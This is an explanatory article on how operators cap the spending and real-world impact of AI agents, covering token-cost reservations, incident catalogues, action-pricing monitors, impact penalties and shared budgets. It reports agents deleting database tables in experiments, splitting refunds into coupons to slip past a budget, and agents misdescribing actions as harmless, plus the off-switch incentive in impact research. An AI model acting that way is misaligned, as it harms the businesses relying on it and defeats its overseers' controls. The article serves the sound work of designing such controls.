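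The shop can split its rules among several monitors. Schneider shows that monitors working together enforce all of their rules at once, so adding one never weakens the others. But separate limits do not enforce a shared limit. If a card and a digital wallet each have a limit of $100, the agent can spend $200 in total.

To achieve complete mediation, the shop has to list everything its agent can spend or change, and then every credential and network connection that makes this possible. It can keep the model key in the gateway, the payment credential in the refund program, and the email password in a program that counts messages. The agent's machine should be able to connect only to those three programs. If an employee later gives the agent a web browser to track parcels, the shop has to go through the list again, because the agent could also use many websites to place orders or send messages.

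## Reserving and settling the cost of each call

Even if every model call passes through the shop's gateway, the gateway cannot calculate a call's cost in advance, because the reply may be 50 tokens long or 8,000. Hotels handle a similar problem by placing a hold on a guest's card at check-in and charging the actual bill at check-out.

### Reserve, call, settle

The same approach works for model calls:

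1. Estimate the most the call could cost, from its input tokens and the maximum number of output tokens the request allows.
2. Reserve that amount atomically, which means checking that it fits in the budget and setting it aside in one step that no other call can interrupt. If it does not fit, refuse the call.
3. Make the call, with the output maximum written into the request.
4. Settle the call by recording its true cost in the ledger.
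5. Release the rest of the reservation.

Suppose a budget has $0.50 left, and a call has 40,000 input tokens at $3 per million and at most 8,000 output tokens at $15 per million. These prices are illustrative.

reservation = 40,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 8,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.12 + $0.12 = $0.24

While the call runs, $0.26 is available for other calls. If the reply uses 1,000 tokens, the call settles at $0.135 and releases $0.105, leaving $0.365 available.

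This extends the monitor's rule S + u ≤ B to calls that are still running. The gateway admits a call that could cost u only if S + H + u ≤ B, where H is the total of current reservations. Settling a call never raises S + H, so that sum stays within B however many calls are running.

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives working code for this procedure. Its example uses invented prices and a support ticket with a budget of 2 cents. Before each request, the code asks the provider to count the input tokens. It prices them all at the highest input rate, because tokens that the provider stores in its cache may cost more than ordinary ones. The code reserves 1.46 cents for the first reply and settles at 1 cent. It refuses a second reply, which would also need a reservation of 1.46 cents, even though the remaining 1 cent would cover another reply at the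 same cost as the first.

Some providers use reservations for their own token quotas. Databricks, a data platform, reserves 500 output tokens for a request with a 500-token maximum and returns 150 if the reply uses only 350, according to Microsoft's *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*.

A reservation protects a budget only if the amount finally deducted cannot exceed it. Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to many companies' models, sometimes reserves too little. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a request with 4,000 countable input tokens and a maximum of 1,250 output tokens. Bedrock reserves 5,250 tokens of quota but deducts 9,000 after a 1,000-token reply, because it counts each output token as one in the reservation and as five at settlement. This does not affect the customer's bill, which depends on actual use, but a money budget that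 worked this way could be overspent.

### Calls that start together

Suppose an agent with $0.50 left starts ten of the $0.24 calls at once. If each call only checks the balance, all ten pass, because none has recorded a cost yet. Together they can spend $2.40, which is $1.90 over the budget. Even if every reply takes only 1,000 tokens, the ten calls spend $1.35.

With atomic reservation, the first call reserves $0.24 and the second brings the total to $0.48. The third would bring it to $0.72, so the gateway refuses it and the seven that follow.

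After the two admitted calls settle at $0.135 each, $0.23 remains, one cent too little for another reservation. The agent can still make a third call if it lowers the output maximum to 7,000 tokens, which reduces the reservation to $0.225.

The check and the reservation have to happen in one place. OpenAI's code uses a lock, which lets only one part of a program change the ledger at a time, but the lock works only within a single running program. If several programs share a budget, OpenAI advises keeping the budget in a shared store that checks and reserves in one operation.

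LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a simpler method in a widely used gateway. The gateway compares a session's accumulated spending with its budget before each call and adds the call's cost afterwards. Because the gateway doesn't reserve money for calls in progress, a session that has spent $4.99 of a $5 budget can start several large calls at once. The spending counters also expire after an hour by default, so operators with longer sessions need to change that setting.

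A check that reserves nothing can still reject calls that clearly cannot fit the budget. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running long-lived agents that uses such a check this way and makes a reservation for calls that go ahead.

### A catalogue of overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent, drawn from public issue reports on GitHub. Khan began with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars and kept those that offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs. Khan then searched the issue reports of 21 projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

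The full catalogue has 110 entries: the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. In another case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the tool got stuck in a loop while compacting its conversation history.

Khan searched for failures, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are. It also leaves out closed products such as Cursor. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget-related search terms and found candidate reports in 12 of them. Only one person classified those reports, often from little more than a title and first comment.

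For the main catalogue, a second person independently labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. The two raters agreed 89.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would produce about 35% agreement given how often each label occurs, so κ = (0.894 − 0.35) / 0.65, or about 0.84, which is high. But those four labels do not match the division into incidents, gaps, requests and borderline cases, so this agreement does not directly support the count of 63.

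The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44, so the counts by cause are rough. Khan's largest group is retry loops, with 27 of the 110 entries, followed by 22 in which users could not see costs properly. Eleven entries involve agents that delegate work to other agents.

Khan found no case in which developers fixed the problem before any user had paid for it. This suggests that many projects added limits only after somebody had lost money, although a collection of users' complaints is unlikely to include problems that were fixed earlier.

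### Testing locks and counters

Khan also built a budget library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. A program can split a budget or hand it to another agent, but code that tries to copy a budget or spend the same money twice does not compile. The spending cap itself works by ordinary reservation.

To test the delegation problem, Khan had three sub-agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call reserved $0.00031 and cost $0.00023.

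| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls admitted | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust library, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust library, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents passed the check before any recorded a cost. The locked counter in the table was written in Python. A similar one in Rust also never overshot, though Khan tested it with a shorter prompt. The runs were nearly identical, so they show how the race works but not how often it happens in practice. With a budget of 69 units or more, the same faulty code would have caused no overshoot, so an ordinary test could have missed the bug.

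The safe methods also blocked work that would have fit within the budget. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but the lock admitted only one because two reservations came to 62. If a blocked sub-agent had waited for the first call to settle, 37 units would have been free, enough for a second reservation. Splitting the budget admitted no calls because each share was only 20 units, too small for a reservation.

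For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did as well as the Rust library, with no overshoot in 30 runs. In another test, the library, a locked Python counter and Agent Contracts all stayed within a 2-cent budget. The library's advantage is that it protects against a programmer forgetting the lock.

Khan also compared the library with five other setups on a retry loop, again with a 2-cent budget. All five overspent in every run, and the library never did. But three of the five limit the number of steps instead of dollars, and the other two check the cost after each call, so the result mostly confirms that such limits cannot enforce a dollar budget exactly. A further 160 runs, with two models and varying randomness in their replies, are better evidence that reservation works. In those runs, the library never overspent or wrongly refused a call.

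### The cost of a safe estimate

Khan's default method estimates the input tokens from the number of bytes in the request. This is fast, but the estimate is usually far too high. For Anthropic's models, the method doubles the estimate because requests with complicated tool descriptions had up to 1.88 times as many tokens as the byte count suggested. Khan says the resulting reservations are four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the ratio of reservation to actual cost averaged 6.2, with a median of 2.5.

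When an account is billed for actual use, a reservation adds no cost, but it can stop an agent early. Khan tested the library in Rig, a Rust framework for agents, with 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, or about 0.18 cents each, and the library refused the other 18. Reservations were about 5.6 times the actual cost, so the next task needed roughly 1.04 cents when only 0.96 cents remained. At the actual cost per task, the remaining money would have paid for about five more tasks.

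An estimator that adapts to earlier calls reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the call's cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens reduced it to 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. That delay matters little for a long research task but would be annoying in a live chat.

Counting the input exactly does not help much if the output maximum is too high. AWS re:Post describes a request to Claude Sonnet on Bedrock that leaves the maximum at its default of 64,000 tokens. With 1,000 input tokens, Bedrock reserves 65,000 tokens, although the reply uses only 100. In the earlier example, lowering the output maximum from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 would reduce the reservation from 24 cents to 15 cents, so 50 cents would cover three simultaneous calls instead of two.

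A service can also stop a reply partway. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes one that counts output tokens as the model produces them and ends the reply when the customer's output quota runs out. The limit then depends less on an estimate, but the customer may get an incomplete answer.

### When the outcome is unclear

A gateway may crash or lose its connection before it receives the cost of a call. Zhang's system therefore saves each reservation to persistent storage before it sends the request. If it can establish that the request never started, it releases the reservation. If the provider may have acted on the request, the system charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement, and it does not blindly resend the request. In the earlier example, a call that may have cost nothing would take 24 cents from the budget.

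OpenAI's code is stricter. If it cannot confirm a call's cost, it keeps the reservation and permanently stops the run. But it holds the ledger only in the program's memory, so restarting the program erases both the reservation and the record that the run should stop.

A call that times out may still be billed, because the provider may continue working after the client stops waiting. If a program automatically retries a call twice under one 24-cent reservation and the provider bills all three attempts, the total can reach 72 cents. OpenAI's code turns automatic retries off. A gateway that allows them needs a new reservation for each attempt.

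Failed attempts can also be missing from the operator's records. In *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reported being billed for about 256,000 tokens that were missing from their own database. The program retried failed calls but recorded usage only for successful ones. The user suspected the retries or hidden reasoning, but the cause is uncertain. If the limit of 300 output tokens per call held, 256,000 tokens would have required more than 850 unrecorded attempts.

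Cancelling a reply can also leave its cost uncertain. When a model streams its reply, the usage figures arrive at the end, so a client that disconnects early may never receive them. According to OpenRouter, cancelling stops the billing at OpenAI and Anthropic, but AWS Bedrock, Google and Mistral continue processing and charge for the whole reply. If the shop cancels the example call after 500 output tokens, it may owe 12.75 cents or as much as 24. The ledger should hold the full 24 cents until the shop can check the bill.

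### Hidden reasoning and changing prices

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers bill the reasoning tokens as output even when the customer cannot see them, so a ledger that counts only the visible reply will understate the cost of the call.

According to provider documentation, a request's output maximum limits hidden reasoning for at least some models, although Khan argues that it does not and that hidden reasoning therefore also breaks the upper bound. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the maximum a "hard ceiling on total output", including reasoning. A post in *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes guidance that OpenAI's equivalent setting covers both reasoning and the final answer. If the provider applies the maximum as documented, a reservation based on it already covers the hidden tokens.

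The gateway has to reserve for a call's output maximum, because the separate reasoning budget that some Claude models accept is only a target. Anthropic's example sets a reasoning budget of 10,000 tokens and an output maximum of 16,000, so the reservation must cover 16,000 tokens, or 24 cents of output at the illustrative price. Lowering the maximum would save money, but it might end the call before the model reached its answer.

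The reservation also depends on a correct price list. If the price of output rises from $15 to $20 per million tokens and the shop doesn't update its ledger, the example call costs 28 cents with a full 8,000-token reply, but the ledger reserves only 24. OpenAI's code requires the operator to record when they last checked the prices, but they may have changed since. The code also stops the run if the reply comes from an unexpected model or processing tier, since either could change the price.

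Tool fees, such as a charge for each web search the provider runs during a call, need their own reservations. OpenAI's example excludes these fees, along with storage and special rates for regions or long inputs.

### Relying on the provider's figures

Settlement usually relies on the provider's own usage report. Khan cites four cases, reported by users of the Python agent framework Pydantic AI, in which usage data was missing or wrong. To measure the effect of such errors, Khan simulated providers that reported only a fraction of each call's actual cost. Each row of the table covers 1,000 simulated sessions with a 2-cent budget.

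| Share of the true cost reported | Sessions over budget | Average overspending |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| One half | 666 | 13.9% |
| One fifth | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| One tenth | 1,000 | 354.4% |

When the provider reported one fifth of the cost, average spending reached 2.4 times the budget rather than five times. The sessions stopped when reported spending was only about 48% of the budget, because the remainder was too small for the next reservation. Large reservations therefore limited the overspending by accident, but the ledger showed no sign of it.

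In the same simulation, correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over budget from 1,000 to 593, and the average overspending from 138% to 23%. Few operators could check that often. OpenAI's cost reports show daily totals, so an operator cannot use them to work out what a single ticket cost, and its project spending limits may not take effect immediately.

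An operator who doubts the usage reports can instead charge every call its full reservation. The budget then holds even if the reports are wrong, provided that the prices, the input count and the output maximum are right. With the shop's $3 limit per ticket, this allows 12 of the example calls, compared with 21 if each is settled at its true cost of 13.5 cents.

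## Putting a price on the impact of an action

The gateway can reserve 24 cents for a model call because the provider's price list puts use in dollars, a call that the agent never makes costs nothing, and the output maximum limits the bill. The harm from a mistaken email has no set price. To enter that email in a ledger, the shop has to choose a unit of harm, decide what to compare the outcome with, and work out a charge before the email goes out.

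### Charging for what the shop cannot recover

Refunds are the easiest case because the loss is already in dollars. If the agent refunds $200 by mistake, the shop may get some of the money back. The residual loss is what it never gets back. Nobody knows that figure in advance, so the charge is a high quantile of it, a figure that the loss will rarely exceed:

charge = the smallest amount x for which P(residual loss ≤ x) ≥ 0.95

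Suppose that in 95% of past mistakes the shop permanently lost no more than 90% of the refund. The charge for a $200 refund is then $180. A budget of $5,000 a day allows 27 such refunds, which use $4,860, and the monitor blocks the 28th.

Charging the full $200 would allow 25, so recovery makes little difference here. It matters more for actions that are easy to undo. If the agent orders $1,000 of stock by mistake and the shop can cancel at least 95% of such orders for a $30 fee, the charge is only $30.

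*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a ledger of this kind, in which trusted software deducts each effect's residual loss from a budget and blocks any effect that would exceed what remains. Mohammadi considers conservative pricing the main unsolved problem, because effects differ in kind, their descriptions may be dishonest, and losses may occur together. The total error from underpricing an action also grows with every agent that takes it.

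Whether losses occur together matters even in the refund example. If all 27 refunds are mistakes and their losses are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one loss exceeds $180. If one fraudster obtained all 27, the shop may recover nothing from any of them. The shop is still fairly safe, because it can lose at most $200 on each refund and $5,400 on all 27. Many actions have no maximum loss, and a 95th percentile doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of cases are.

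The shop also has to decide whether the charge should reflect how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose 2% of refunds are mistaken. If the shop calculates the 95th percentile of losses over all refunds, the charge is zero, because 98% of refunds cause no loss. The agent could then issue any number of refunds.

Using an average avoids this problem. *CASEL* (2026) defines the expected loss from a tool call as the probability that the call is wrong multiplied by the consequence if it is, and can add up these losses in a ledger. If an estimated 2% of refunds are mistaken and each mistake costs $180, the expected loss per refund is 0.02 × $180 = $3.60, and the $5,000 budget allows 1,388 refunds. That limit is reasonable on an ordinary day, but if customers discover a story that always fools the agent, it allows 1,388 mistaken refunds, which cost about $250,000. The shop needs the budget most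 on days like this, when the 2% estimate is wrong.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) estimates each step's tail risk, the risk of unusually large losses, and rejects any step whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget. For the shop's refunds, the simplest safe choice is to assume that every refund is a mistake and charge $180 to the budget for each one.

### An email to 10,000 customers

Suppose the agent proposes to email all 10,000 customers a $20 voucher as an apology for late deliveries. The shop can estimate the cost of the vouchers from past campaigns. It can guess how many customers will unsubscribe and what each was worth. But if the agent puts every address in the "To" field, it also discloses the customers' addresses to one another. Much of that harm falls on the customers, and the shop has no market price for it.

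Any price the shop invents will have odd results. If disclosing one customer's address costs $5, a $5,000 budget lets the agent disclose 1,000 addresses on any day when it makes no refunds. If the price is above $5,000, the budget never permits a disclosure, and a ban would have the same effect. A shared budget also lets one kind of action use up the budget that an unrelated one needs. If the morning's refunds use up most of it, the agent might be unable to email customers about a dangerous product.

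Multiplying the charge for one email by 10,000 does not work either, because the emails are identical and if one is wrong, they all are. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the voucher is a mistake, and that every customer who receives one will use it. The expected loss is 40 cents per email, or $4,000 for the whole mailing, which fits the budget. But the shop faces a 2% chance of losing $200,000.

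Separate budgets avoid the need to convert everything into dollars. The limits here are invented.

| Effect | Unit | Charge for the mailing | Daily budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Messages | Recipients | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Money promised | Dollars | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Personal data disclosed | Customers whose data others can see | 0, or 10,000 if the addresses are visible | 0 |

The monitor allows an action only if it fits every budget, as with the resource limits in an Agent Contract. It would refuse this mailing for two reasons, or three if the addresses are visible. The agent could still use up every budget on the same day, so the shop has to set each one low enough that it could bear the combined impact.

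### Who describes the action

A charge is no more reliable than the description of the action it is based on. If the agent supplies that description, it can get more actions approved by calling them harmless, and a customer can persuade it that a refund is reversible. Even an honest agent may be wrong, just as all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their own token use. The shop therefore needs to describe each tool in advance and keep the description where the agent cannot edit it.

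*POLAR* (2026) attaches such descriptions to tools and uses them to score how far an action can be reversed. In simplified form, leaving out a weight that belongs to each annotation, the scores are:

| Description of the tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | 1 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with some loss | 1 − loss weight |
| It is reversible within a stated bound | 1 if the bound still holds, otherwise 0 |
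| It uses something up irreversibly | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The shop could turn these scores into charges by multiplying the amount at stake by one minus the score. If recovering a mistaken refund has a loss weight of 0.9, the score is 0.1 and the charge for $200 is again $180. The third row depends on the current state as well as the tool. An order that the shop can cancel for free within 24 hours scores 1 on the first day and 0 on the second.

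When one tool can do almost anything, the charge for a call needs to reflect the command as well as the tool's description. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tested a tool that sends any command to a database. When the pricing software treated every call as a general external action, it charged 230 for a command to delete a table, and the command ran because the budget was 500. After Chen changed the software to read the command, the charge rose to 1,000 and the software blocked the command. Chen's fix covers only the command patterns in the test, so giving the agent narrower tools would be safer.

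### Pricing actions like an insurer

Chen's approach resembles insurance. Before each action with an outside effect, software compares the risk of taking it with the risk of a safe default, a less committal action with the same purpose. Instead of sending an email, for example, the agent can save a draft. The companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), defines the difference as a toll:

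toll = risk(loss if the agent takes the action) − risk(loss if it takes the safe default)

If the toll is negative, the charge is zero. The operator has to fix the safe default in advance. Otherwise, a risky action could be compared with another risky one, which would make its toll look small.

The risk function turns a range of possible losses into one figure. Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure:

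risk = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γ × loss)]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, and a higher γ gives more weight to large losses. For a refund with a 2% chance of losing $180, the average loss is $3.60. The formula gives $9.62 with γ = 0.01 and about $102 with γ = 0.05, so the choice of γ can change the price tenfold. Chen chose this family partly because it is consistent over time. If one plan is certain to look at least as risky as another tomorrow, it must also look at least as risky today. Some common measures of tail risk can violate this rule.

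Calculating the exact toll of every action would take too long, so the software uses a cautious estimate called a reserve. The software sorts actions into seven classes, using facts about each tool rather than the agent's description of its actions.

| Class | Example in a shop | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | Do it |
| Add a record | Save an internal note | Do it |
| Small payment | Issue a small coupon | Do it |
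| Change a record | Update an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destroy a record | Permanently delete an account | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund | Draft it for approval |
| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Ask a person |

In the first three classes, the safe default is the action itself, so the toll is zero. In the others, the software checks and deducts the reserve as it does the reservation for a model call, but never returns the unused part. The budget can therefore run out well before actual losses equal the full budget.

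The companion paper proves that total tolls, like total spending, stay within the budget if no reserve is too low. The reserves are statistical estimates, so this guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence that 27 reserves are all high enough, Chen's standard method splits the 5% chance of error equally among them. Each reserve must then be sufficient with probability 1 − 0.05/27, or about 99.8%. The shop's 95th-percentile charge is too low to meet this requirement.

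### Splitting a refund into coupons

Exempting small payments from the budget creates a loophole, which Chen tested with a budget of 500. The software blocks a $500 refund because it requires a reserve of 675, which exceeds the budget. Ten $50 coupons require no reserve, so the agent can give away the same $500.

To close the loophole, the price has to depend on the total that a customer has received over a period. If E is that total, Chen's reserve for the whole amount is:

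Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0)

The charge for each new payment is the resulting increase in Φ. These increases add up to the final value of Φ minus its starting value, so the total charge for ten $50 coupons is 675, the same as for one $500 refund. The companion paper proves that this holds however the total is split, if all the payments count towards the same total. A customer with two accounts could still get around this by splitting payments between them if the shop tracks the accounts separately.

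Even with equal prices, the budget can stop a set of coupons only partway through. The first coupon is free and each later one uses 75 units, so a budget of 500 allows seven coupons, worth $350, before it blocks the eighth. Chen's software therefore prices the whole set before it allows the first coupon. This works only if the software can identify everything in the set before the agent starts.

### What the experiments found

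Chen simulated five customer-service cases, including a suspicious refund, a goodwill coupon and a request to delete an account. The simulation also counts a loss when the agent wrongly turns down a legitimate request, because otherwise refusing everything would look ideal. In the table, "authority" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the software allowed, weighted by each action's class and the money involved.

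| Budget | Authority allowed | Average loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A fixed cap on each action allowed about 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287. The budget of 700 allowed slightly more authority and halved the average loss. This is encouraging, but five invented cases cannot show how the method would perform in a real shop.

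A second experiment showed that a budget large enough to cover the worst action gives almost no protection against it. The experiment recorded three models working on a database in 360 runs and replayed their proposals under different budgets. With a budget of 5,250, there was no loss. At 6,250, the average loss was $227, and no run carried out a destructive action. At 6,500, the budget could cover the reserve for deleting a table, about 6,400, and 53% of runs carried out a destructive action. The average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 when nothing blocked the agent.

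Chen also ran the three models live on two database tasks. With a budget of 500, the software prevented all losses in 30 runs, but that was almost inevitable because the harmful actions had reserves of more than 5,000. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted a table in all five runs of one task, while the third did so in two of five. The same budget can therefore carry different risks with different models.

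Chen writes that no budget can put a number on reversing a commitment to an outside party, but the software does assign numbers to such commitments. When Chen replayed recorded airline bookings, many went through once the budget reached 750. An operator who agrees that some commitments can't be given a number should leave them out of the budget and require approval for each one.

Charging for risk also does not guarantee better behaviour. According to the companion paper, an agent may stop if it has no safer way to do its task, or it may shift to a plan that causes harm elsewhere.

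### Attempts to measure impact in general

Chen's classes and POLAR's descriptions require somebody to think of each kind of effect beforehand. Some AI safety researchers tried to avoid this by measuring impact in general. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, and subtracted a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

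β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured deviation by how many situations the agent could no longer bring about:

deviation = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states of the world, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose a world has four states, all fully reachable from the baseline. If the agent breaks a vase and can never return to the two states with an intact vase, the deviation is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, but it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

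Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and checks how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the agent could earn 10 and 6 for two goals if it does nothing, and 4 and 8 if it acts. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so with λ = 0.67, acting reduces the agent's reward by about 0.34.

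The formula penalises gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty, because staying on makes every goal easier to achieve.

Both methods depend heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner cannot eat it |
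| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The penalty misses delayed damage unless the agent also simulates the future |

The first failure occurs because the diner's meal changes the world irreversibly, and the penalty counts that change against the agent. A shop that used its opening bank balance as a baseline would likewise count the rent against the agent. The second failure occurs because the vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counts as a lasting deviation.

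The researchers tested these ideas in small grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility, both with the stepwise baseline, avoided the bad behaviour in all three worlds they used to compare baselines. In Turner and colleagues' five worlds, the full version of their method passed all five tests, relative reachability with an inaction baseline passed three, and an agent with no penalty passed two. The extra goals were random, and in one world as few as five were enough to prevent side effects, perhaps because most actions that ruin one goal also ruin many others.

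These results are hard to apply to the shop's agent. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside tiny worlds, and the full version of Turner and colleagues' method used a perfect model of its world. Both methods also produce a penalty rather than a budget, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, and nothing limits the total impact.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise further objections:

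- Doing nothing may be dangerous. A car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash.
- Some repairs are desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase, but the stepwise baseline gives it no credit for doing so.
- In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes a great deal. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one lets real damage through.
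- A large change may be good, and a small one terrible.

The objection about doing nothing also applies to Chen's safe defaults. Holding a refund for approval protects the shop's money but may leave a customer unable to pay a bill. The objection about size is more basic, because deciding which changes are bad requires somebody's values, and the general measures were meant to reduce the need to specify such values.

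Later researchers extended attainable utility to more complex environments and tried rewarding agents for staying able to do future tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the value calculations with scores from smaller models and adjusts the penalty's weight as losses occur. This method controls the average rate of harm but is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

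### Privacy loss, an impact that adds up

Privacy is unusual because mathematicians have a unit for measuring one kind of harm and a proof of how it accumulates. Statistics that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. For example, if the average salary of 100 employees is $50,000 and the average without employee 1234 is $49,900, then employee 1234 earns $59,900.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published results. A calculation Q is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results A:

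P(Q(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(Q(D′) ∈ A) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The definition supplies what the shop's email lacked: a unit (ε), a baseline (the same dataset with one record changed), and a limit that whoever writes the calculation can set by choosing ε before running it.

If two calculations on the same data have privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if an attacker studies both results together. No comparable rule exists for adding up the impact of emails or refunds.

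Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, used this property to manage privacy like processor time. Their system, PrivateKube, extends Kubernetes. It divides a stream of personal data into blocks, such as one for each day, and gives each block a fixed privacy budget. A program that trains a model on the data uses three operations:

- *Allocate* sets aside the budget that the program requests from each block. If any block has too little, the program gets nothing and cannot read the data.
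- *Consume* permanently deducts what the program used, and must succeed before the trained model leaves the system.
- *Release* returns any budget that the program did not use.

This is the same reserve-and-settle procedure used for model calls. When a program finishes, Kubernetes can give its processor to another program, but the privacy budget the program used is permanently gone. Once a block's budget runs out, PrivateKube removes the block.

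Granting early programs' requests in full could leave no budget for later ones, so PrivateKube unlocks each block's budget gradually. In one version, each of the first N programs to request a block unlocks 1/N of that block's budget. If one of these programs requests no more than that share of each block, the scheduler grants the request immediately. Larger requests wait, and the scheduler grants the smallest first.

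Luo and colleagues tested this on a single block. Three-quarters of the programs each requested 1% of the block's budget, and the rest each requested 10%. Serving programs in order of arrival satisfied 28, and dividing the budget evenly satisfied at most 38. PrivateKube satisfied up to 100, the most possible, which it reached by giving the whole budget to small programs and none to large ones. An operator who cares more about a few large projects would need a different rule.

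More precise accounting can also let an operator safely approve more releases within the same budget. Under the simple addition rule, 100 equal releases with a common type of noise weaken the protection by a factor of 100. With Rényi differential privacy, a more precise method, the operator can prove that the same releases weaken it by a factor of only √100, or 10.

Luo and colleagues assume that programmers using PrivateKube add the noise correctly and that their programs use no more than their allocation. An operator could not assume this of an agent that writes its own queries, so the database would have to add the noise itself and deduct the query's use from the budget before it returned an answer.

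## Holding many agents to one budget

PrivateKube counts every program that uses a block of data against the same privacy budget, whoever runs the program. Spending and other impacts also need a shared budget when several agents can cause them. Limits on one agent's actions bound only that agent's total, so an operator who doubles the number of agents doubles the possible loss without changing any agent's limits.

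Conventional software has already caused a loss of this kind. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $115 per order, so a limit on the loss from any one order would probably not have prevented this. According to the US financial regulator, the SEC (2013), Knight's controls could not block orders that pushed the firm's total exposure past its limits. Knight also had not linked the account that received the trades to those controls.

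### Fifty purchasing agents and a price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the same problem in a company where 50 agents order supplies. Each agent buys for one product line, may spend at most $50,000 on an order, and has a limit on how often it can order. The company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 over the simulation's 1,000 time steps. It recovers an average of 75% of each order's value, and the rest counts as a loss.

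The simulated agents propose orders at random and are not language models. At each step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order, typically for about $15,000. Then an alert warns that a supplier's prices are rising, and the chance rises to 5% for 50 steps. Buying early makes sense for each product line, and every order is within its agent's limits.

As a rough estimate, the agents propose about 24 orders in the 950 ordinary steps (50 × 950 × 0.0005) and about 125 in the 50 steps after the alert (50 × 50 × 0.05). If orders average $17,000 and all of them go through, the expected loss is 149 × $17,000 × 0.25, or about $630,000.

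### Reserving on three ledgers at once

The proposed solution is a ledger that all the agents share. It counts 52% of each order's value against the budget, because in 95% of cases the company loses no more than that. Every order has to fit within the budgets of the agent, its workflow (the group of agents working on one process) and the company.

Suppose an agent proposes a $40,000 order, for which the charge is $20,800. The budgets and balances here are invented.

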